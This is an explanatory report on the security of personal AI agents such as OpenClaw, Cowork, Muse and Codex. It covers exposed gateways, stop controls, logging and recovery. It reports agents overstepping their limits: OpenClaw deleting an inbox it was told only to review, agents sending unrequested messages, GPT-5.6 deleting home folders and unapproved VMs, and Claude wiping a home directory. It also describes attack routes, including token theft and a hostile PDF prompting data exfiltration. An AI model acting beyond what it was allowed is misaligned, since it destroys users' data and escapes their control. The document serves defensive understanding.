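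| The service that relays messages | False commands to registered computers | The session itself, since it runs there | False commands that seem to come from Ana |
| The computer that runs the app or gateway | Local files, and probably the app's signed-in access | Local files, and probably the app's signed-in access | Local files, and the access tokens in OpenClaw's configuration |

TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found password-stealing malware that had copied a victim's whole OpenClaw configuration. The configuration holds API keys and tokens for the services the agent uses, so the thief could control the agent as if they were its owner.

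### OpenClaw gateways open to the internet

The gateway also serves a control page that the owner opens in a browser. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by default it accepts connections only from the same machine, and the project recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere. Many owners instead put the gateway directly on the internet.

Several companies scanned for these gateways in early 2026. Censys searched for the titles of OpenClaw's control pages. Bitsight counted over nearly two weeks, as Cruz describes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) gives SecurityScorecard's first figure, and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) gives a much higher one. A later Censys count is available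 second-hand from longform.social.

| Scanner | Date | Exposed gateways | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz |
| SecurityScorecard | Reported 9 February | 28,663 addresses in 76 countries | SiliconANGLE |
| SecurityScorecard | Reported 12 February | More than 135,000 | Constantinescu |
| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | longform.social |

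Constantinescu treats the jump to 135,000 as a sign of rapid growth. Since lower counts had been reported the same day, it seems more likely that the scan was still finding gateways that were already exposed. longform.social compares the 135,000 with the 63,070 from the end of March and finds a drop of about 53%, but those numbers come from different scanners. Censys' count nearly tripled over the same two months, though Censys may have changed its method too. The scans show that tens of thousands of gateways were exposed, but not whether exposure was growing or shrinking by spring.

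Most exposed gateways still required an authentication token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Estimates differ on the share with an exploitable flaw. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4% of the deployments it observed, while SiliconANGLE gives 63%. The sources also disagree about who was at fault. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network by default, which contradicts Censys. The default setting may have depended on the version or on how people installed it.

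Attackers could also exploit gateways that were kept off the internet. In an entry dated 1 February, MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a flaw that let an attacker run code on the owner's machine after the owner opened one malicious link. Techzine reports that the attack worked even when the gateway accepted only local connections. The owner's browser runs on the same machine as the gateway, so a hostile page in that browser could access the authentication token. OpenClaw's developers had fixed the flaw on 29 January, but most of the gateways found in the scans were running older versions.

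### Requests trusted because they seemed local

The one-click flaw is one of a group of flaws in which the software trusted something because of where it seemed to come from, without verifying who had sent it.

Meta paid its $300,000 bounty for the clearest example. The authentication check on Muse's test machines accepted any request with a particular *header*, a labelled line of extra information, and a second proxy layer later let requests from the internet include that header too. The check hadn't changed, so testing it alone would probably have missed the problem. eWEEK recommends that engineers retest such assumptions after every migration.

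OpenClaw had a related flaw that affected only some setups. An owner can put a proxy in front of the gateway to sign people in and pass each person's identity to the gateway. The gateway accepted this information from the proxy's network address, but if the proxy ran on the same machine, every other program there had the same address. Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains that any local program that could reach the gateway could therefore supply someone else's identity. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832*, the repaired gateway rejects such requests from its own machine unless the owner has explicitly allowed them.

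Patrick Wardle, founder of the Objective-See Foundation, disclosed a third case on 21 September 2026, four days after Meta released Muse's Mac app. According to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026), an undocumented setting determined where the app sent speech for transcription. Without special macOS permissions, any program running under the user's account could change that setting and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle showed that a hijacked Muse session could report the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and make the phone scan for nearby Bluetooth devices.

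Meta removed the setting from the released app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. David Singleton of Meta called the flaw a local privilege escalation rather than a remote exploit, because the attacker already had to be running a program on the Mac. Wardle replied that this is not hard to achieve, since criminals regularly trick people into pasting harmful commands.

Singleton's description is accurate but understates what the attacker gained. Anthropic dismissed a report about Cowork's Windows VM on similar grounds, but in that case the attacker could probably read the same files without Cowork. Malware on a Mac normally can't locate the owner's phone, but with Muse's token it could, because the agent connects the Mac to other devices and accounts. The stolen token made the attacker look like a legitimate client. Sheasha describes client apps that connect directly to the owner's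 VM, so the attacker didn't need to defeat the protections in Meta's cloud.

Phones have the same weakness. Meta paid $50,000 for a report of a flaw in Muse's Android app. The flaw let another app on the phone load a hostile page inside a privileged part of Muse, where the page might have obtained credentials.

A personal computer runs browsers, games and downloaded tools, so running on the same machine is little evidence that a program is safe. A gateway should require a secret from every caller, including local ones, and check which website a browser request came from. An app should send its token only to addresses that other programs can't change. Tying the token to a key in the computer's security chip, as the *Agent Authenticator* proposal does, would also make a stolen copy much less useful on another computer.

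### Scheduled and self-started work

Agents can also start work on a schedule, without a person sending each command. A Cowork user can tell Claude once to check email every morning or compile a report every Friday. OpenClaw's *heartbeat* wakes the agent at set intervals to decide whether anything needs doing. Events such as a new notification can also trigger work, and some agents look for useful work on their own.

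Unattended runs generally use the permissions that the owner has already granted, so Ana's agent has the same access to her connected folders and email at night as it does when she is at her desk. A standing permission matters more in an unattended run because it removes the only point at which the agent would have had to wait for her.

When a Dispatch task needs permission, the prompt goes to the user. Anthropic says that if nobody answers within ten minutes, the software denies the request and the task continues without that action. Some tools are marked as needing a person, and the software can refuse a call to one of these if nobody is there to ask, even if the user once chose "always allow". Pluto Security found that a dispatched agent's access to the screen expires after 30 minutes.

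Denying a permission request by default is right when the user doesn't answer, since someone who is asleep hasn't consented. But continuing the task can still do harm if a later step depends on the one that was refused. If Ana's agent asks to read her bank notifications at 3 a.m., gets no answer and goes on to send payment reminders, it could write to clients who paid the day before. Microsoft's agent made this kind of mistake when it shut down a machine after only three of five safety checks. A safer scheduler would track which steps depend on each other and hold the reminders until the bank check succeeds.

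When an agent starts work on its own, there is also no request to compare the work with. TechRadar describes an OpenClaw user whose agent wrote a legal rebuttal to an insurance company and sent it without being asked. The rebuttal happened to help him, but he hadn't decided to start a dispute. A badly configured heartbeat can also run up a large bill overnight, so TechRadar advises owners to set a spending limit with the model's provider, where the agent's settings can't override it.

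Reuters found more cases in internal posts by Meta employees, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*. In one employee's regular chat with Muse about fishing weather, Muse included the balances of two bank accounts that the employee had never connected. Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A colleague said that Muse's default setup on Android had permission to read notifications. Meta called these isolated incidents and said that the model had invented many of the apparent account mix-ups and that Muse uses other apps only with explicit permission.

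Reuters reproduced the Signal access with outside help, so the access was real. Nobody has publicly explained the bank balances. The employee couldn't tell whether they came from a stranger's account or were made up, because nothing he had asked for accounted for them. If software labeled every unprompted message with its trigger and source, such as "from a notification at 14:05", users could at least tell real data from invented data.

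OpenAI avoids part of this by keeping dots read-only when nobody has assigned them a task. Meta's Rule of Two would also bar a dot that reads both strangers' emails and private files from acting at those times, because its owner isn't there to approve anything. If a read-only dot misjudges what would help, it makes a bad suggestion that the owner can ignore. Ana loses little under this restriction, since she can read a reminder drafted overnight at breakfast.

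Even with read-only access, an agent working in the background can still collect more private information than its owner expected, and it could affect later sessions by silently writing to its memory. Read-only access also has to exclude any lookup that sends private data to an outside service.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, let OpenClaw look through a real email inbox. Yue wrote on X that the agent's instructions were to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting mail.

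Yue traced the failure to *compaction*, the step in which OpenClaw summarises a long conversation to free up space. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The model then continued with the task it still had, cleaning up the inbox.

No attacker was involved, and the model may not have disobeyed any instruction still in its context. The safeguard was a sentence in a conversation that the software was designed to shorten. The problem did not appear during weeks of successful use on the test inbox because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Saving the instruction in a file that always loads would have helped, but the model could still have ignored it. An email connection without delete permission would have blocked deletion regardless of what the summary contained.

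Yue tried to stop the agent from a phone but couldn't, and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. TechRadar also reports that the agent deleted a large part of the inbox before it stopped. It is unclear from Yue's account why the messages failed. A chat message is generally just more text for the model to process. It may wait until the current run finishes, and the model then has to interpret it and decide to comply, so it is a poor way to stop a model that has already lost track of its instructions.

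### What a dependable stop control needs

How much an agent destroys before it stops depends on its speed and on two delays:

actions completed = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes for the stop to take effect)

Suppose an agent deletes 60 emails a minute and Ana notices after two minutes. The numbers are invented.

| How Ana stops it | Emails deleted |
|---|---|
| She takes three minutes to reach her computer | 300 |
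| A button on her phone works within five seconds | 125 |
| She is asleep and notices after seven hours | about 25,000, if she has that many |
| The software pauses after every 20 deletions until she approves more | 20 |

Even if a stop button works instantly, an agent can keep acting until someone notices a problem. Unattended work therefore needs a limit on the number of irreversible actions, enforced by code that keeps its own count, so that the count doesn't reset when a summary drops half the conversation.

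The stop button is still important when someone is watching. Pressing it should make ordinary code halt the agent loop, without relying on the model to interpret a message. The button needs its own route to the computer or server so that it works when the agent is busy or the chat view has frozen, as Pluto Security saw with Dispatch. It also has to stop everything the agent has started, including child sessions that could carry on after their Dispatch parent halts and scripts that can keep running without the model. Scheduled runs should stay off too, or the next heartbeat might resume the job half an hour later.

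After a stop command, the software should confirm what has stopped and which actions had already gone through. If the phone can't reach the computer, the app should show that the stop failed.

Stopping an agent should be easier than starting it, because a thief who starts Ana's agent may be able to use it to steal from her, whereas stopping it would only cause a delay. Any device she is signed in to could therefore have a stop button, but resuming would require her fingerprint or a fresh sign-in.

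Anthropic says that users can stop Claude at any point during computer use, and in its Dispatch guide it tells them to know how to disconnect or revoke access quickly. How to do this depends on where the agent runs. Quitting the desktop app cuts off a Dispatch task, since the task runs there. If Ana quits the app during a cloud session, the agent would lose access to her computer but could continue with email. She can stop that by revoking the agent's access on her email provider's website, which works without the agent, its vendor's app or her home computer. She would do well to find that page before she boards the train. Revoking access may not take effect immediately, because some providers let a token already issued work until it expires.

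## Logs, recovery and administrators' controls

Once Ana has stopped her agent, she has to find out what it did and undo as much of it as she can. To do this, she needs a detailed log of its actions and backups of her data that it couldn't change. She has to set up both before anything goes wrong.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose the agent is matching invoices when hidden text in a thief's PDF leads it to email Ana's bank letters to a stranger. The incident could appear in a log in very different ways.

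| Part of the record | Minimal log | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | "Match this month's invoices", typed by Ana at 09:02 |
| Content read | One attachment opened | The PDF, its sender and its text |
| Action | Mail search, then one email sent | The search for bank letters, the recipient's address and the attached files |
| Permission relied on | Allowed | A standing permission to send email, granted in March |
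| Result | Success | The email provider's own record that it accepted the message |

Nothing in the minimal log looks wrong, because Ana had allowed the agent to search her mail and send messages, and both calls worked. Anthropic says that no signal remains to be found afterwards, which is true of a list of authorised calls. But the fuller record would show that the agent searched for bank letters just after opening the PDF, and that Ana hadn't asked it to. It wouldn't prove that the PDF caused the search, because it records the order of events but not the model's reasons.

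The text the agent read is the most useful part of the log and also the riskiest to keep. A log that includes it holds a second copy of Ana's inbox, including password reset links. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy among the field's open problems. Software could save only a reference to each email, but the reference is useless once someone deletes the email. Keeping the full text for a few months and the other fields for longer seems a fair compromise, although some poisoned memories would take effect after the text had been deleted.

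OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, according to advice that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May (*Case Study*, 2026). An owner who reboots after an incident therefore erases the evidence. IMDA recommends moving the logs to a permanent folder and having a separate system that the agent can't access handle logging.

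### Why security software can't see inside Cowork

Many companies install endpoint security software on employees' computers to monitor programs, files and network connections for signs of an attack. During a local Cowork session, this software detects the VM as a single program but can't monitor activity inside it, because the VM is isolated to confine the agent. A cloud session runs on Anthropic's servers, where the customer can't install anything. Security software on the employee's computer may still detect that a file in a connected folder has changed, but not which script changed it or why.

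Anthropic offers exported event logs instead. Cowork can send them to a company's own log server through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists five types of event: requests to the model, tool results, decisions on tool calls, user prompts and errors. The decision events distinguish calls that the user approved from those that software approved automatically. Anthropic says newer versions of the desktop app can also record a classifier's verdict.

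By default, the events contain only metadata, such as a tool's name and whether the call succeeded. They include prompts and tool details only if an administrator turns that on. A company that keeps the default gets something close to the minimal log in the table.

The export can also fail. According to Anthropic's setup guide, the exporter runs inside the VM, which silently drops the logs if administrators restrict network access but forget to allow their own log server. They could then mistake the missing logs for a lack of activity. A program that gained root in the VM could presumably stop or falsify the export, so this design falls short of IMDA's advice to keep logging out of the agent's reach.

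### Why an exported log is not live monitoring

Anthropic's engineers wrote that administrators retrieve Cowork's events after the fact, not through live monitoring. Anthropic's newer guide, *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, says the events stream to the customer's server, which should shorten the delay. But *Claude Cowork (OpenTelemetry)*, documentation from the data-leak prevention vendor Nightfall, still calls the export "monitor-only".

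If an agent emails bank letters at 09:05, an administrator who retrieves the logs at 18:00 learns of the theft almost nine hours later. A streamed event might trigger an alarm within seconds, which could stop a second email but not the first. Exported logs only help people respond, whereas endpoint security software can often block a suspicious program before it does damage.

Companies can now at least get a full record afterwards. In March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a company's reviewers use to retrieve records. It told companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* has since announced that the API covers Cowork, in beta for Enterprise customers. The transcripts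 include prompts, tool calls and tool results, so a reviewer could read the thief's PDF as the agent received it.

### What organisations can see of Muse

Muse gives its owner an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. In September, Columbus looked for an equivalent for employers and found none. Meta's launch documentation described no log export to security systems, administrator's console or link to data-leak prevention tools, and VentureBeat found none of these in the product either.

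An employee can still connect Muse to a work account. If they connect an app through the usual sign-in page, the service records a grant that the employer's security team can look up. But they can also give Muse an API key, which creates no such grant. The team then has to check who has been issuing keys, or look through the connected service's logs, where Muse's actions may well appear under the employee's name.

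VentureBeat had Muse add a row to a live Google Sheet, which took nine seconds. The sheet belonged to a personal account, so the test doesn't show whether a company's controls would have detected or blocked the change. Muse is a consumer product, and in September employers had to rely on the controls in the services it connected to, though Meta may have added its own since.

### How GPT-5.6 deleted home folders

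In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, several users reported that its flagship version, Sol, had deleted their files. One of them, Matt Shumer, wrote that it had deleted almost everything on a Mac. The post drew 4.5 million views, according to coverage collected by the AI Incident Database.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's programming agent Codex, investigated "a handful of reports". In the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Sottiaux explains that the deletions most often happened like this:

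1. The user had turned on full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of the agent's actions.
2. The model wanted a temporary folder and tried to redirect `$HOME` to it. `$HOME` is a setting that normally holds the location of the user's home folder.
3. The model then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but shouldn't happen even with full access, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. A handful of reports can't show how rare they were unless we also know how many people ran Codex with full access.

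OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the new models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in programming tasks, though still at low rates. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case from the card. A user had approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted the work on them.

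The card also includes a test of whether models can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. OpenAI had given earlier models extra prompts telling them to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. Sol did slightly worse on the test than GPT-5.5. The test covered only overwriting, so even a perfect score would have been little evidence that a model wouldn't run a cleanup command on the wrong folder.

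In August, OpenAI changed Codex to check the target of a deletion before deleting it and made it harder to turn on full access by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report in The Decoder. If ordinary code does the checking, it can block the deletion of a home folder even when the model issues the command. OpenAI has also found that its later model GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions.

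A Claude model made a similar mistake while testing a safeguard against it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked for a script to clean up after agents. Claude Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, and the script correctly identified the home folder as dangerous to delete. The test's cleanup step then reused the variable that held the home folder's location and deleted the folder. Guillemot noticed and stopped the process, but too late to prevent the loss.

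Guillemot had no daily backup but reconstructed most of the data from version control, session logs and other sources. The logs helped because they contained some of the lost work as well as a list of actions. Sol had started to delete the home folder of Joey Kudish, a developer, after finishing its task. Kudish restored the files from backups.

### What Ana can undo

The table assumes that Ana uses Gmail, Google Calendar and a Mac with their usual settings.

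| What the agent did | Can she reverse it? | How long she has |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an email to the trash | Yes | 30 days |
| Deleted an email permanently | Usually not | – |
| Sent an email | Only if something delayed it | Up to 30 seconds with Gmail's own "undo send" |
| Deleted a calendar event | Yes, though guests may already have received a cancellation | About 30 days |
| Moved a file to the trash | Yes | Until someone empties the trash |
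| Deleted a file with a shell command | Only from a backup or snapshot | As long as she keeps the copy |
| Saved a bad edit over a good file | Only from a backup, snapshot or earlier version | As long as she keeps the copy |

Permissions can change which row an action falls in. If an agent may move mail to the trash but not delete it permanently, Ana has a month to notice a mistake. In Cowork's no-delete mode, the deletion rows no longer apply to a connected folder, but the last row still does.

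A *snapshot* records the state of a disk or folder at one moment so that software can restore it later. Hourly snapshots would limit Ana's loss to an hour of work. A snapshot taken just before each task would be better, because she could compare it with the current files and restore only those the agent had damaged, without losing her own edits.

The agent must not be able to change the backup. An agent with full access to a user's Mac could also erase a backup disk that is plugged in. A folder that syncs to the cloud isn't enough either, because the service copies deletions to the user's other devices. The user can then recover the files only while the service keeps them in its trash or version history.

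Email needs a delay instead, because nobody can take back a message once it is sent. Gmail's "undo send" works in its own apps but probably doesn't cover messages sent through a connector, so the connector would have to hold them itself. If the agent writes twelve reminders at 3 a.m., the software could send them at 10 a.m. unless Ana cancels some. This is weaker than an approval prompt because the messages go out even if she doesn't look, but she doesn't have to do anything when they are right.

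Restoring files doesn't repair a compromised agent. IMDA recommends rebuilding the agent's environment from a clean image rather than just restarting it, and replacing its credentials. It says the owner may also have to review or roll back the agent's long-term memory. A rollback has to use a copy made before the memory was corrupted. For example, if a thief's account number got into the agent's notes in March, restoring a backup from April would bring it back.

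### Administrators' settings

Companies can prevent some of these problems centrally. Anthropic gives Cowork administrators some settings that apply to managed computers, which their company configures remotely, and others that apply to the whole organisation.

| Setting | Applies to | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off local MCP servers | Managed computers | Stops servers that employees configured or that came with plugins | Remote connectors |
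| Turn off desktop extensions | Managed computers | Stops servers installed as extensions | Remote connectors |
| Network policy | The organisation | Limits which sites a cloud session can reach | Misuse of the allowed sites |
| Turn off "always allow" | The organisation | Requires fresh approval for every call that needs permission | Careless approval of the extra prompts |
| Forbid sessions without approval prompts | The organisation | Stops employees from letting the agent run unchecked | The same |
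| Require a trusted device and recent sign-in | The organisation | Blocks cloud sessions from unknown devices | An intruder at an enrolled device |

The settings for managed computers also limit cloud sessions that work through the desktop app. With local MCP servers turned off, a cloud session can use only the file tools on that computer, and only in connected folders. But these settings don't apply when an employee signs in on a personal laptop, so a company that relies on them should also require trusted devices.

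Administrators need to decide separately whether to allow remote connectors. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its own directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests testing those others first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm. This test catches connectors that are malicious from the start but not ones that become malicious later.

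### Advice from Singapore and the Frontier Model Forum

IMDA and the Frontier Model Forum both say agents should have only the access a task needs, be held to enforced limits that a prompt can't override, and get a person's approval before taking irreversible actions.

IMDA is much more specific, partly because it writes about a single product. It cites a count of more than 400 known OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April, over 100 of them rated high and more than ten critical. It advises individuals not to use the open-source version for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. Ana's invoices contain bank details, so on a strict reading she shouldn't use OpenClaw for this job.

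The forum, whose brief covers agents in general, divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers and users. It accepts that some users are more skilled and more tolerant of risk than others, and may choose sensitive uses. It recommends audit logs "where appropriate", while IMDA wants every action logged and attributable. The forum is also less confident than IMDA about human oversight, and warns that approval prompts may create only an illusion of oversight if people click through them. IMDA's answer is to test the prompts, including what the agent does when a user refuses approval.

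IMDA's advice is more useful to someone in Ana's position because it tells them what not to do. The damage does grow with the permissions a user grants, as the forum says, but most users can choose only from permissions that vendors designed.

China published OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers in March, and IMDA lists it among its references. IMDA's advice applies a broader framework for AI agents it released in January.

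### What one person can realistically do

Much of IMDA's list is hard to follow without an IT department. Ana won't run her own egress proxy or credential vault, and a second computer just for the agent is expensive for a few hours of invoicing a month.

She can, however, follow IMDA's advice to give the agent its own accounts. If she sets up a separate address for invoices and payment notices and connects only that mailbox, the agent can't read her bank letters or the password resets for her other accounts, even though the providers don't offer narrower permissions. Clients will take a while to switch to the new address, and she will have to forward some messages by hand.

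Ana can run a small version of IMDA's control tests in a few minutes. She can ask the agent to open a harmless file outside its folder and check that the software refuses. She can also give it a folder of copies to clean up and see whether it waits for approval before deleting anything. These tests can reveal a bad configuration, but they don't prove that the boundary would hold against an attacker.

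A typical user is unlikely to read full logs. For email, the Sent folder is a decent substitute because the provider creates it, though an agent with permission to delete mail could remove messages from it. Checking the folder and the list of standing permissions once a month is probably as much as most people will keep up.

The backup matters most because it lets Ana recover her files whether an attacker, the model or she herself caused the loss. She should keep one copy on a disk that she unplugs after backing up, and test it by restoring a file once.
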